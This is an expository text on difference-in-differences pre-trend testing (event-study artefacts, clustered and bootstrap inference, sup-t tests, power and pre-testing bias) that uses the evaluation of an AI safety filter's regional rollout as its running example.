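Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often the choice of estimator matters in practice by using AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers. Replacing the ordinary regression with averages of separate comparisons changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of cases, but the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 3.9%. Standard errors were 40% larger on average. For the imputation method of Borusyak and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 12.0%, 2.8% and 9%.

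These figures are reassuring about effects but less so about pre-trend tests. Excluding the pre-launch averages lowers the rates of sign changes to 12.3% and 8.2%, which implies that more than a quarter of the pre-launch averages changed sign. Some of these changes are noise around zero. Hull also found fewer sign changes with the imputation method where more units were never treated, but a rollout that reaches everyone has no never-treated units. Running several estimators takes little extra work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an evaluation of the AI coding tool Cursor in open-source projects, checks for pre-trends with all three.

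### False breaks at launch

Readers of an event-study plot usually look for a bend or a jump at the launch date, because a steady drift would not produce one. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that some popular software plots such a break even when nothing happened at launch, because it calculates the coefficients before launch differently from those after.

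Suppose the gap between first-wave and waiting regions falls by two reports every month, from 16 in month −3 to 6 in month 2, and the filter has no effect. The table shows the results of applying three methods to these gaps.

| Month | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Every month minus month 0 | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Before launch: minus the previous month. After launch: minus month 0 | – | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
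| Before launch: minus the earliest month. After launch: minus the pre-launch average | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −7 |

The first row of coefficients, from the ordinary regression, follows a straight line. The second row, from the default in the R package for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, is flat until launch and then starts to fall, which could be mistaken for an effect of the filter. The last row, from the default in the Stata package for the imputation method, falls steadily before launch and then jumps up by one at launch. This jump grows with the length of the pre-launch period. In Roth's simulation, with 16 periods before treatment and an upward trend of 0.5 per period, the expected coefficient drops from 7.5 to 4.25 at launch.

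Under parallel trends, all the pre-launch values in the table would be zero, so each default still gives a valid test. But comparing the pre-launch estimates with the post-launch ones is misleading. For Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, a software option solves this by fixing the base period (`base_period = "universal"` in the R package `did`, `long2` in the Stata package `csdid`). With that setting, its pre-launch estimates are identical to those from Sun and Abraham's method, according to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022). For the imputation method, Roth suggests plotting the pre-launch estimates separately.

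Two other packages, fect and did2s, have a default that could matter more for AI rollouts. They measure pre-launch gaps against predictions fitted to the same pre-launch data, which shrinks the coefficients. With a single launch date, this multiplies each coefficient by the share of units that are never treated. If a deployment reaches 90% of the regions, a pre-launch gap of ten reports would appear on the plot as a gap of one.

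### Standard errors when there are few waves

A region's outcome in one month usually resembles its outcome in the next, so treating the months as independent gives standard errors that are too small. Evaluators therefore cluster the standard errors, allowing for any correlation within a block of observations. The block should be the unit for which the developer chose a launch date. If the developer launched by region, a million users in eight regions make eight clusters.

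Clustering works poorly when few blocks contribute to a coefficient, which is common far from the launch date. In the divorce data, South Dakota was the last state to reform, in 1985, eight years after Wyoming, so the eight most distant pre-reform coefficients depend on South Dakota alone. Abadie and colleagues found that the clustered standard errors did not reflect this loss of precision.

Suppose an AI rollout launches in three waves, in months 4, 7 and 13, and the data start in month 1. The first wave has three months of data before launch, the second has six and the third has 12. Only the coefficients for months −1 and −2 use all three waves, and the six most distant use only the third. A step between months −2 and −3 could therefore appear just because the first wave drops out of the average. Abadie and colleagues pool distant coefficients into one. Roth suggests plotting each wave's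 average outcome separately or restricting the plot to units with at least three periods on each side of the launch.

A wild block bootstrap can correct the critical values when clustered standard errors are too small. The evaluator fits the regression, then randomly chooses, with equal probability, whether to keep or reverse the signs of all the residuals from each region. The evaluator adds these residuals back to the fitted values, estimates the regression again, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the resulting t-statistics shows how large they tend to be by chance alone.

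Even resampling can fail when there are very few regions. Austin, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Which Policy Works, and Where?*, simulated laws that had no effect and compared two ways of testing for an effect. The jackknife, which leaves out one state at a time, rejected the true null hypothesis too often when few treated or few comparison states remained. It could not be calculated for a wave of one state.

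Randomisation inference reassigns the launch dates among the states and checks how unusual the actual result is. It rejected close to 5% of the time for overall and wave-level effects. But with eight states and one launch at each of two dates, there are only 56 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or 1.8%. For the effect in one particular state there are only 14, so without smoothing the p-value could not fall below 7.1%. An evaluator could test pre-trends the same way, by reshuffling the regions' launch dates and using only the months before the first launch, but the p-values would have the same limits.

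### Separate, joint and sup-t tests

The more pre-launch coefficients an evaluator tests, the more likely at least one is to look significant by chance. With 14 independent coefficients, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. If the shared reference month gives each pair of coefficients a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 35%.

A joint test asks whether all the coefficients are zero at once, and combines them into one statistic that allows for their correlation. A sup-t test keeps the separate t-statistics but raises the critical value so that a false alarm anywhere in the set occurs only 5% of the time. To find this value, the evaluator takes the following steps:

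1. Estimate the pre-launch coefficients and the correlations between them.
2. Draw one random value for each coefficient from a joint normal distribution with mean zero, variance one and those correlations. This imitates a set of t-statistics in a world without pre-trends.
3. Record the largest absolute value in the draw.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value.
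5. Reject parallel pre-trends if any estimated coefficient is more than that many standard errors from zero.

The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.21 for two coefficients with a correlation of 0.5, and to about 2.8 for 14 coefficients with the same correlations. The three rules can disagree even with two coefficients, as the table shows for two invented datasets. The joint statistic's critical value in that case is 5.99.

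| Estimates for months −1 and −2, in standard errors | Separate tests | Joint test | Sup-t test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.7 and −1.7 | Pass | Reject (11.6) | Pass |
| +1.05 and +2.1 | Reject | Pass (4.4) | Pass |

In the first dataset, neither estimate is unusual by itself, but positively correlated estimates are rarely this far apart. In the second dataset, the estimates lie on a straight line through month 0, as a steady differential trend would produce, and only the separate tests reject the null hypothesis.

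The sup-t test is practical because its critical value also gives a uniform confidence band, which is easy to plot and covers all the true coefficients at once 95% of the time. Joint tests have a further weakness with clustered standard errors, because the bias from having few clusters grows with the number of coefficients.

### Size and power in the divorce-law simulation

Abadie and colleagues measured how well these procedures work on realistic data. They kept the reform dates of the American states and generated 25,000 artificial sets of divorce rates in which the reforms had no effect. Trends were parallel in half the sets, while in the other half the reforming states followed a separate linear trend, just steep enough for the clustered sup-t test to detect it half the time. Each test covered 14 pre-reform coefficients and had a nominal size of 5%.

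| Test | Rejects when trends are parallel (size) | Rejects when trends diverge (power) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, clustered | 42.9% | 76.4% |
| Sup-t, clustered | 14.6% | 50.0% |
| Sup-t, robust but not clustered | 15.5% | 60.7% |
| Sup-t, wild block bootstrap | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Sup-t, clustered, imputation method | 15.6% | 49.5% |

With separate clustered tests, an evaluator would reject more than four in ten valid comparisons. Using the sup-t critical value, which accounts for testing several coefficients, cuts this to 14.6%. Most of the remaining excess over 5% presumably comes from standard errors that are too small, since the wild bootstrap lowers the rate to 4.9%. But the bootstrap test detects the diverging trend in only 31% of the flawed studies.

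The power figures are not directly comparable, because a test that rejects more often when trends are parallel will also tend to reject more often when they are not. Abadie and colleagues subtract size from power. By this measure, the unclustered sup-t test does best, at 0.45, followed by the clustered one at 0.35 and the bootstrap at 0.26. The measure treats a false alarm and a missed trend as equally bad, but an evaluator of a safety filter may consider a missed trend worse, because it could lead a developer to rely on a filter that does nothing.

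The simulation had 48 states and 41 years of data. An evaluator of a rollout across eight regions with a year of history would have much less data, so a correctly sized test would probably have even less power.

### Trends that cancel in the average

Two regions in the same wave can trend in opposite directions. Suppose reports rise by three a month in region A and fall by three a month in region B, relative to regions still waiting. If the two regions have equal weight, the wave's average trend is parallel to the comparison group's, and every pre-launch coefficient has an expected value of zero.

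If the drifts continue to offset each other, the estimate for the wave as a whole is unbiased. But an evaluator who reports results by region would wrongly find that a filter with no effect adds three reports in A and prevents three in B. The offset also depends on each region's share of the wave's conversations. If A's share were two-thirds, the wave would drift upwards by one report a month.

Austin and colleagues recommend checking pre-trends at the same level as the effect of interest. In their re-analysis of minimum wages, the overall effect of −0.052 on the logarithm of teenage employment hides state estimates that range from −0.105 in Michigan to 0.016 in Montana. They warn that this spread does not prove that the effects differ, because noise or diverging trends in individual states could also produce it.

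Trends can cancel in the same way between groups of users within a region, for instance if reports are rising among new users and falling among established ones. They can also cancel between waves, because each event-study coefficient averages over every wave with data at that distance from launch. An evaluator who plans to report effects for new users or for a single wave should test each of those groups separately and include all of their coefficients when calculating the sup-t critical value.

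## Working out what the test would miss

A pre-trend test rejects parallel trends only if the data clearly contradict them. This limits false alarms, but not how often the test misses a real drift. When the data are noisy, almost any rollout will pass. *Back to Feedback* (2025) cites a case in which a pre-trend test did not reject parallel trends, yet difference-in-differences estimates differed substantially from an experimental benchmark.

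A pass is strong evidence against a drift only if launches without the drift are much more likely to pass than launches with it. In the filter example, a launch passes 95% of the time if trends are parallel and 50% of the time if reports are drifting by 1.96 a month. An evaluator who initially considered the two equally likely should still give the drift a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, after a pass. If the drift is one report a month, a launch passes 83% of the time, so a pass only lowers the probability of that drift from 50% to 47%.

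### The power calculation

An evaluator can work out in advance what the test would miss:

1. Write down a plausible violation, meaning a value of the differential trend δₜ for every month before and after launch. For a steady drift of γ a month, δₜ = γt.
2. Take the covariance matrix of the event-study coefficients from the regression. It gives the variance of each coefficient and how their errors move together.
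3. Suppose the pre-launch estimates are normally distributed around the values of δₜ, and calculate the probability that at least one falls outside its band. This is the power of the test against that violation.
4. Calculate the bias after launch. It is δₜ for the effect in month t, and the average of δₜ for an effect averaged over several months.
5. Compare the bias with the estimated effect, or with the smallest effect that would change a decision.

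In the filter example, the pre-launch estimate has an expected value of 1.96 and a standard error of 1, so it exceeds 1.96 half the time. The post-launch estimate has an expected value of −1.96 and the same standard error, so it falls below −1.96 half the time. The evaluator therefore declares a useless filter effective ten times as often as a 5% test should. Roth points out that these two probabilities are equal whenever the trend is linear, the treatment has no effect, and there is one coefficient on each side of the launch with the same variance. These figures cover all launches, and the average bias can be even larger among those that pass the test.

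The table repeats the calculation for other drifts, still with one pre-launch coefficient. It also shows the average effect over the first six months, which has a standard error of 0.76 if every coefficient has a standard error of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Drift per month | Chance that the test detects it | Bias in month 1 | Bias in the six-month average | Chance that a useless filter has a significant six-month average |
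|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 63% |
| 1 | 17% | 1 | 3.5 | Over 99% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.96 | 6.9 | Almost 100% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.8 | 9.8 | Almost 100% |

The bias grows every month after launch, but the test measures only one month of drift before launch. The test would miss a drift of half a report a month 92% of the time, yet that drift would make the filter look effective in most six-month evaluations.

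### Choosing a plausible violation

The first step, choosing the violation, is the hardest because the calculation is only as realistic as that choice. One way to find a realistic size is to pretend that the launch happened earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared monthly posts in several types of Reddit community with posts in hobby communities, which a chatbot cannot easily replace. They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when any gap had to come from drift.

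This changed how they interpreted one of their results. Posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). But the curiosity communities had already been shrinking by roughly 18% a year on the same comparison, which accounts for the whole estimate. A developer with a few years of logs could run the same check on its own regions. Because the pretend launches overlap, 66 of them provide much less information than 66 independent rollouts would.

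An evaluator can also choose a level of power and calculate how large a bias the test would miss at that level. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, a study of whether grades rose more in courses that rely on unsupervised work students can do with AI. Their pre-trend tests would miss a differential trend of 0.013 grade points per semester half the time, and that trend would bias the estimated effect by 0.121 points. This bias is larger than their own estimates, which were 0.010 and 0.071 depending on how they modelled the pandemic, and about the same size as the 0.12 that an earlier study of a Texas university had found.

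The study measures its coefficients relative to autumn 2019, the last semester before COVID-19. The bias is about nine times the slope because the semesters the study counts as post-ChatGPT come, on average, nine and a half semesters after that baseline.

### Roth's survey of published papers

Roth applied the power calculation to 12 of 70 published economics papers with an event-study plot. Of the other 58, 43 lacked the data to reproduce the plot, nine gave no standard errors, three did not measure their coefficients relative to a pre-treatment period, and three made no causal claim. All 12 papers plotted a confidence interval for each coefficient, but only one reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend the data could rule out.

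For each paper, Roth kept the original number of periods and covariance matrix, and assumed that the estimates were normally distributed. Roth then added a linear differential trend and adjusted its slope until at least one pre-treatment coefficient would be significant 50% or 80% of the time. Finally, Roth calculated the bias in the average post-treatment effect and how often a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect.

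Trends that the tests would detect 80% of the time often caused a bias about as large as the published effect, and sometimes larger. In the most extreme paper, even a trend with a 50% chance of detection caused a bias larger than the published effect, and the confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. In the median paper, a trend with the same chance of detection left the interval containing the true effect about 55% of the time. With the steeper trends, which had an 80% chance of detection, that share fell to about 20% in the median paper and 2% in the worst. Power of 80% is a common target in study design, but it gave little protection here because a trend has to be steep before the test detects it that reliably.

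The estimated effect in the first period after treatment was much less distorted. With trends that the test had a 50% chance of detecting, the lowest coverage in any paper was 81%. Most of the distortion in the average effect came from later periods, when the trend had had more time to accumulate.

Roth cautions that the sample contains only papers that leading journals published with an event-study plot. It may therefore contain too many weak tests if journals favour insignificant pre-trends or researchers leave out plots that show significant ones. Roth also notes that the calculations cover only linear trends. In the *Online Appendix for "Pre-test with Caution"*, Roth (2021) tried random shocks to the groups instead. With shocks that the tests would detect half the time, 95% intervals contained the true average effect between 71% and 90% of the time, depending on the paper. In most of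 the papers, this was better than under linear trends.

### More months before launch

If the drift is steady, the groups are further apart in earlier months, so adding earlier months makes the drift easier to detect. The next table extends the filter example, again with separate tests, standard errors of 1 and correlations of 0.5.

| Pre-launch coefficients | False alarms if trends are parallel | Drift per month detected half the time | Bias in the six-month average from that drift |
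|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.93 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Some of the improvement comes from a higher rate of false alarms. Even with five coefficients, a drift that the test has a 50% chance of detecting would make a useless filter appear to have a significant effect over six months about 30% of the time.

If the evaluator is mainly worried about a steady drift, testing the slope of a line through the pre-launch coefficients makes better use of the extra months than a joint test of all the coefficients. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a study of firms' returns to AI, compared the two tests on simulated data. When there was a differential trend, the joint test detected it in 70% of the datasets and the slope test in all of them. But when the trends were parallel, the slope test wrongly rejected them in 20% of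 the datasets, compared with 10% for the joint test. These rates are rough because there were only 30 simulated datasets.

Extra months of pre-launch data help much less if the drift is accelerating. Suppose the monthly fall in the gap between first-wave and other regions doubles every month, reaching 0.125 reports, then 0.25, then 0.5 in the month before launch. The pre-launch coefficients, going back in time, are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never reach 1 however far back the data go. After launch, the gap falls by 1, then 2, then 4, so by month 3 the bias is −7. If the drift is slowing instead, the test is more likely to detect a steep early trend that causes little bias later.

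Old data can also describe a process that no longer exists. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where trends before 2019 would reveal very little. AI logs have a similar problem, because a three-year record may span several versions of the model. The growth in reports under a retired model depends on that model's weaknesses and on what its users had learned to do with it. If the current model has been live for four months, one month is the reference, which leaves only three coefficients to describe the drift that might continue after launch. In the filter example, the third row of the table would then apply, however long the logs were.

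Including months in which some users may already have had the system can also hide a drift. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, affected activity on Reddit. It counts January to July 2024 as the period before treatment, although Google first launched AI Overviews in May, so the last of these months may already contain some of the effect. Over the full period, neither of the study's two outcomes had a significant differential slope. With only the months before the May launch, the slope for the number of people commenting became significant (p = 0.026). This drift was downwards, so if it continued, it would have made the estimated positive effect look smaller. An evaluator should run the test both with and without the months that an early release or an older model could have affected, and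 give more weight to the shorter period if the results differ.

### Many observations, little information

A year of daily logs contains 365 observations per region, but these hold less information than 365 independent observations would, because consecutive days resemble each other. When half of each day's deviation carries over into the next day, 30 daily figures estimate the monthly average about as precisely as ten independent ones. When nine-tenths carries over, they estimate it about as precisely as two.

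Averaging over more months can make a before-and-after comparison less precise. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) derives a formula for the variance of the difference between the average before treatment and the average after it. Suppose each month's noise has a variance of 1. If the noise is independent between months, the variance of the difference is 2 with one month on each side of the launch and 0.17 with 12 on each side. If nine-tenths of the noise carries over from each month to the next, the variance rises from 0.20 to 0.73, because adjacent months share most of their noise, which the subtraction removes, while months far apart share much less.

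The Reddit data showed a similar pattern. Ibrahim and Zaki found that communities' changes in posting varied more when the periods compared were further apart, which suggests slow drift in each community rather than monthly noise. With 26 informational communities, the smallest decline they could detect with 80% power was about 14%, and they concluded that adding months would not let them detect a smaller one.

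A short pre-launch period also makes it hard to measure how much noise carries over from one period to the next. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies with 500 units and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The power to detect the effect was 92% with independent noise, 76% with a carry-over of 0.5, and 70% with a carry-over of 0.7. But with five pre-treatment periods and a true carry-over of 0.3, the usual estimate of carry-over was about −0.12. A planner who relied on that estimate would expect 93% power and get 80%. Ghose Chowdhury suggests correcting the estimate for this bias or, without pre-period data, reporting power for a range of carry-over values from 0 to 0.7.

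Adding units usually raises a pre-trend test's power more than adding days. In simulations from *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2026), the test's power to detect the same trend rose from 26% with 500 units to 78% with 2,000. But the units' noise has to be largely independent, so extra users in the same regions would add little if most of the noise came from regional news or holidays.

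Rare incidents also limit what the test can detect. Suppose the first-wave regions and the other regions each have about 20 serious incidents a month, out of millions of conversations. If incidents occur independently, each monthly count has a variance of about 20. An event-study coefficient combines four such counts, so its standard error is the square root of 80, or about nine. With one pre-launch coefficient, the test would detect a drift of 18 incidents a month only half the time, even though a downward drift of that size would eliminate almost all first-wave incidents within a month. Splitting the counts by day would not change this, because the number of incidents stays the same.

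An evaluator may therefore have good power for one outcome and very little for another in the same rollout. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated software teams that adopted AI tools at different times. With 12 teams observed for a year, an evaluator would have at least a 98% chance of detecting the effect on how often teams release software. An evaluator would need about 48 teams to have an 89% chance of detecting a change of about four percentage points in the share of releases that fail. Both figures assume error-free measurement and describe the power to detect an effect, but a pre-trend test on the same outcomes faces the same noise. Parallel trends in release frequency would not show that failure rates were also moving in parallel.

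### Software for the calculation

Roth provides an R package called `pretrends`, with a web application for people who do not use R. The evaluator enters the event-study coefficients, their covariance matrix and the months they refer to. The function `slope_for_power` returns the linear trend that the test would detect with a chosen probability. A second function, also called `pretrends`, calculates the test's power against any violation the evaluator proposes, including an accelerating one. It also draws the violation on the event-study plot, so the evaluator can see whether it passes through the confidence intervals.

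In Python, *PreTrendsPower* in the diff-diff package does a similar calculation for linear, constant and custom violations. The constant option suits a one-month spike in the reference month, because the spike shifts every pre-launch coefficient by the same amount.

If no data exist yet, the evaluator has to assume a covariance matrix, perhaps one from an earlier rollout. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) gives formulas for the sample size needed when units start treatment at different times. These formulas are for the power to detect the treatment effect, so the evaluator has to calculate the power of the pre-trend test separately.

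The R package also reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the proposed violation and parallel trends fit the actual estimates. This is useful because an estimate that passes the test can still fit the violation better. In the filter example, a pre-launch estimate of exactly zero is about seven times as likely under parallel trends as under the drift of 1.96. An estimate of 1.9 also passes, but it is six times as likely under the drift.

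## How reporting only after a passed test distorts the estimate

An evaluator who reports an effect only when the launch passes the pre-trend test reports a selected set of estimates. If the groups were drifting apart, the launches that pass are mostly those in which noise hid the drift, and the same noise usually shifts the estimated effect. The resulting change in the average estimate is the pre-testing bias, which is in addition to the bias from the differential trend.

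### Splitting the estimate in two

Roth derives the size of this bias for coefficients that are jointly normally distributed. Take one coefficient on each side of the launch. Let b₋₁ and b₁ be the estimates, and β₋₁ and β₁ their expected values across all launches. Then define

λ = Cov(b₁, b₋₁) / Var(b₋₁)

This is how far the post-launch estimate tends to move when noise raises the pre-launch estimate by one. In the filter example, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, so λ is 0.5. Now remove from the post-launch estimate the part that moves with the pre-launch one:

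u = b₁ − λb₋₁

The covariance between u and b₋₁ is Cov(b₁, b₋₁) − λVar(b₋₁), which is zero by the definition of λ. Since u and b₋₁ are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. Whether a launch passes depends only on b₋₁, so it is also independent of u. The average of u among launches that pass is therefore the same as among all launches, β₁ − λβ₋₁.

Adding λb₋₁ back gives the average post-launch estimate among the launches that pass. Since β₁ = τ₁ + δ₁, it is

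E[b₁ | pass] = τ₁ + δ₁ + λ(E[b₋₁ | pass] − β₋₁)

Here τ₁ is the effect of the measure, δ₁ is the original bias from the differential trend, and the last term is the pre-testing bias. That term is zero if the two estimates are uncorrelated, or if the average pre-launch coefficient is the same among evaluations that pass the test as among all evaluations.

With K pre-launch coefficients, λ becomes a set of K weights, one per coefficient. If all coefficients have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, every weight is 1/(K + 1). The formula holds for any rule based only on the pre-launch coefficients, including separate, joint and sup-t tests. It also applies to any estimator with approximately normal coefficients, such as Callaway and Sant'Anna's, so switching to a method that avoids contamination does not by itself remove the problem.

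### The filter example after a pass

In the filter example, the expected pre-launch coefficient is 1.96, at the upper edge of the band. The lower edge is almost four standard errors away, so a launch passes essentially whenever the noise in b₋₁ is negative. The negative half of a standard normal distribution has a mean of about −0.80. Among the launches that pass, the average pre-launch coefficient is therefore about 1.16 instead of 1.96. Half of that shift carries over to the post-launch estimate:

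E[b₁ | pass] = 0 − 1.96 + 0.5 × (1.16 − 1.96) = −2.36

The average gaps between the first-wave regions and the others show where the extra 0.40 comes from.

| | Month −1 | Month 0 (reference) | Month 1 (filter live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, all launches | 11.96 | 10 | 8.04 |
| Average gap, launches that pass | 11.56 | 10.40 | 8.04 |

A launch is more likely to pass if the gap happens to be small in month −1 or large in month 0, and these two deviations each account for half of the 0.80. The gap in month 1 is not unusual, but the evaluator measures the effect relative to month 0, when the gap is 0.40 too high on average. The filter therefore appears to prevent 0.40 reports even though it has no effect.

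Reporting only after a passed test also lowers the confidence interval's coverage. Across all launches, half pass the test and half produce a 95% interval that misses the true effect of zero. If the two were independent, both would happen in a quarter of launches. With a correlation of 0.5, both happen in a third. The interval therefore misses zero in 67% of the launches that pass, which leaves a conditional coverage of 33%. Among the launches that fail, the interval misses zero a third of the time and the average estimate is −1.56, so the estimates the evaluator discards are on average closer to the truth than those the evaluator reports.

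The next table gives the same calculation for other drifts.

| Drift per month | Launches that pass | Average estimate, all launches | Average estimate, launches that pass | Interval misses zero, all launches | Interval misses zero, launches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 83% | −1 | −1.15 | 17% | 20% |
| 1.96 | 50% | −1.96 | −2.36 | 50% | 67% |
| 2.8 | 20% | −2.8 | −3.50 | 80% | 96% |

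A steeper drift passes the test only when sampling noise hides more of it, so the pre-testing bias grows from 15% of the original bias in the second row to 25% in the last. A drift of 2.8 passes only one time in five, but when it does, the interval almost always excludes the true effect.

Adding pre-launch coefficients has a similar effect. Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, simulated a million datasets with a steady drift of about half a standard error per period. With one pre-launch coefficient, 92% of the datasets passed, and their average estimate was 12% larger than the drift alone would produce. With four, 35% passed, and their average estimate was about twice what the drift alone would produce. With eight, 0.3% passed, their average estimate was more than four times what the drift alone would produce, and 61% of their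 estimates were significant although the true effect was zero. With many coefficients, a dataset passes only if its errors offset the drift across many months, and this happens most easily when there is a large error in the reference month that all the coefficients share.

### What selection does when trends are parallel

If there is no drift, b₋₁ has an expected value of zero, and a two-sided test is as likely to reject a positive estimate as an equally large negative one. The launches that pass therefore still have an average pre-launch coefficient of zero, and their post-launch estimates remain unbiased.

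Its variance falls, however. By the same split into two parts,

Var(b₁ | pass) = Var(b₁) − λ²(Var(b₋₁) − Var(b₋₁ | pass))

Discarding pre-launch estimates beyond ±1.96 reduces their variance from 1 to 0.76. With λ² equal to 0.25, the variance of the post-launch estimate falls from 1 to 0.94. The evaluator still calculates the standard error as if the variance were 1, so the interval is slightly too wide and contains the true effect 95.7% of the time instead of 95%. In Roth's simulations, coverage rose to 97.4% with eight pre-launch coefficients.

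Roth proves that conditioning on a passed test cannot increase the estimate's variance if the set of passing values is convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two passing sets of pre-launch coefficients also passes. Separate, joint and sup-t tests all meet this condition, and the result does not require parallel trends. With the drift of 1.96, the variance among passing launches is 0.84, so the estimates are less spread out but centered further from the true effect.

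The estimates that remain are no longer exactly normal, so their smaller variance does not by itself prove that the interval covers the truth often enough. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024) prove that it does in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*. They use a theorem that the chance of normal variables falling inside both of two convex regions, each symmetric around zero, is at least the product of the separate chances. When trends are parallel, passing the test and having an interval that contains the true effect correspond to two such regions. In large samples, the interval's coverage among passing launches is therefore at least 95%, however the estimates are correlated.

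Both results hold only if the test treats positive and negative coefficients alike. Evaluators sometimes dismiss a pre-trend because it runs in the opposite direction to the effect they found, which amounts to a one-sided test. Suppose an evaluator of the filter rejects only when the pre-launch coefficient is above 1.96, the pattern that a falling trend would produce. With parallel trends, the filter would then appear to prevent 0.03 reports on average. That bias is negligible, but it would grow if the evaluator set a stricter cut-off on one side only.

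### Conditions under which a trend makes the bias worse

The filter example has a steady drift, but the drift need not be steady for selection to add to the original bias. Roth proves that it does so for separate tests under two conditions:

- The differential trend has one sign in every month before launch and the opposite sign after it, relative to the reference month. Any drift that always goes in the same direction satisfies this, whether it is speeding up or slowing down.
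- All the coefficients have the same variance, and every pair has the same positive covariance, which is smaller than that variance. With one pre-launch coefficient, a positive correlation with the post-launch estimate is enough.

The second condition holds if all regions in the treated group launch together and the noise has constant variance (homoskedasticity) and is unrelated from month to month. Rollouts in several waves will generally violate it, because fewer waves contribute to the coefficients far from launch. Roth regards the condition as an approximation and notes that the bias went in the predicted direction in most of the published papers used for the simulations.

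Noise that persists from month to month reduces the pre-testing bias because it weakens the correlation between the coefficients. If the correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.5 and the standard errors are still 1, the bias in the filter example falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

### When selection offsets the original bias

A temporary surge before launch violates the first condition, as does Ashenfelter's dip in job-training studies. In the earlier example of a developer that switches on a filter after a one-month spike of four reports, the expected coefficients are −4 both before and after launch, with standard errors of 2.5. A launch is more likely to pass the test when noise pulls its pre-launch coefficient towards zero, and the post-launch estimate tends to move in the same direction. Among the 64% of launches that pass, the average pre-launch coefficient is about −2.5 and the average estimated effect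 is about −3.3. Selection therefore reduces the bias from 4 to about 3.3.

If the rise in reports is permanent, the estimate is unbiased without selection, so the same shift introduces bias. Reporting only after a passed test moves the average estimate to about +0.7, which makes a filter with no effect appear to increase harmful responses slightly.

Selection can also offset a steady drift if the estimates before and after launch are negatively correlated, which could happen if shocks build up over several months. A news story might gradually raise reports in the first-wave regions over months −1, 0 and 1, lowering the pre-launch coefficient and raising the post-launch coefficient. In the filter example, this would help hide the downward drift before launch and make the filter look less effective afterwards. With a correlation of −0.3, the average estimate among passing launches would be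 about −1.72, closer to zero than the original −1.96.

If the only problem is a model update that coincides with the launch, reporting only after a passed test adds no bias, and the estimate keeps the full bias from the update.

Passing the test also helps when the groups are hit by random shocks. In Roth's simulations with shocks that the test would detect half the time, 95% intervals missed the true average effect in 20% of all datasets and 15% of those that passed, on average across the 12 papers. The shocks were as likely to be positive as negative, so the test mostly screened out the datasets with the largest ones. A later version of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's paper, *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?*, also identifies conditions under which intervals cover the true effect more often after a pass, even though parallel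 trends fail.

An error rate can also fall among passing datasets without any single study becoming less biased. Ghose Chowdhury simulated treatments that had no effect, with a differential trend of 0.1 standard deviations per period. The estimate was significant in 72% of all datasets and in 25% of those that passed, which is still five times the nominal rate. These figures appear to combine datasets of several sizes. Small datasets pass more often and produce significant estimates less often, so part of the fall probably reflects the larger share of small datasets among those that passed.

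### How large the distortion was in published papers

Roth also calculated the pre-testing bias for the 12 published papers, assuming linear trends that the tests would detect half the time. For the effect in the first period after treatment, the median pre-testing bias was 51% of the original bias and the largest was 103%, which roughly doubled the total bias. For the average effect over all periods, the median was about 12% and the largest was 48%.

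The percentages are smaller for the average effect because the original bias from a linear trend grows each period, while the pre-testing bias need not grow. In the filter example, the error in the reference month adds the same 0.40 to every post-launch coefficient, which is 20% of the original bias in the first month but only 6% of the original bias in the six-month average.

The bias from selecting on a passed test usually added to the bias from the trend itself. The two had the same direction in nine papers for the first-period effect and in ten for the average effect. With steeper trends, which the tests would detect 80% of the time, the largest values rose to 120% and 64%.

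Coverage after a pass changed less consistently. For the average effect and the less steep trends, the interval missed the truth more often after a pass in nine papers, less often in two, and equally often in one. The average miss rate across all 12 rose from 42% to 46%, but some papers changed much more, in both directions. In two papers, the miss rate was 49% without selection, but after a pass it was 75% in one and 28% in the other. When the trends were truly parallel, the miss rate after a pass was at most 5%, and as low as 1% in one paper.

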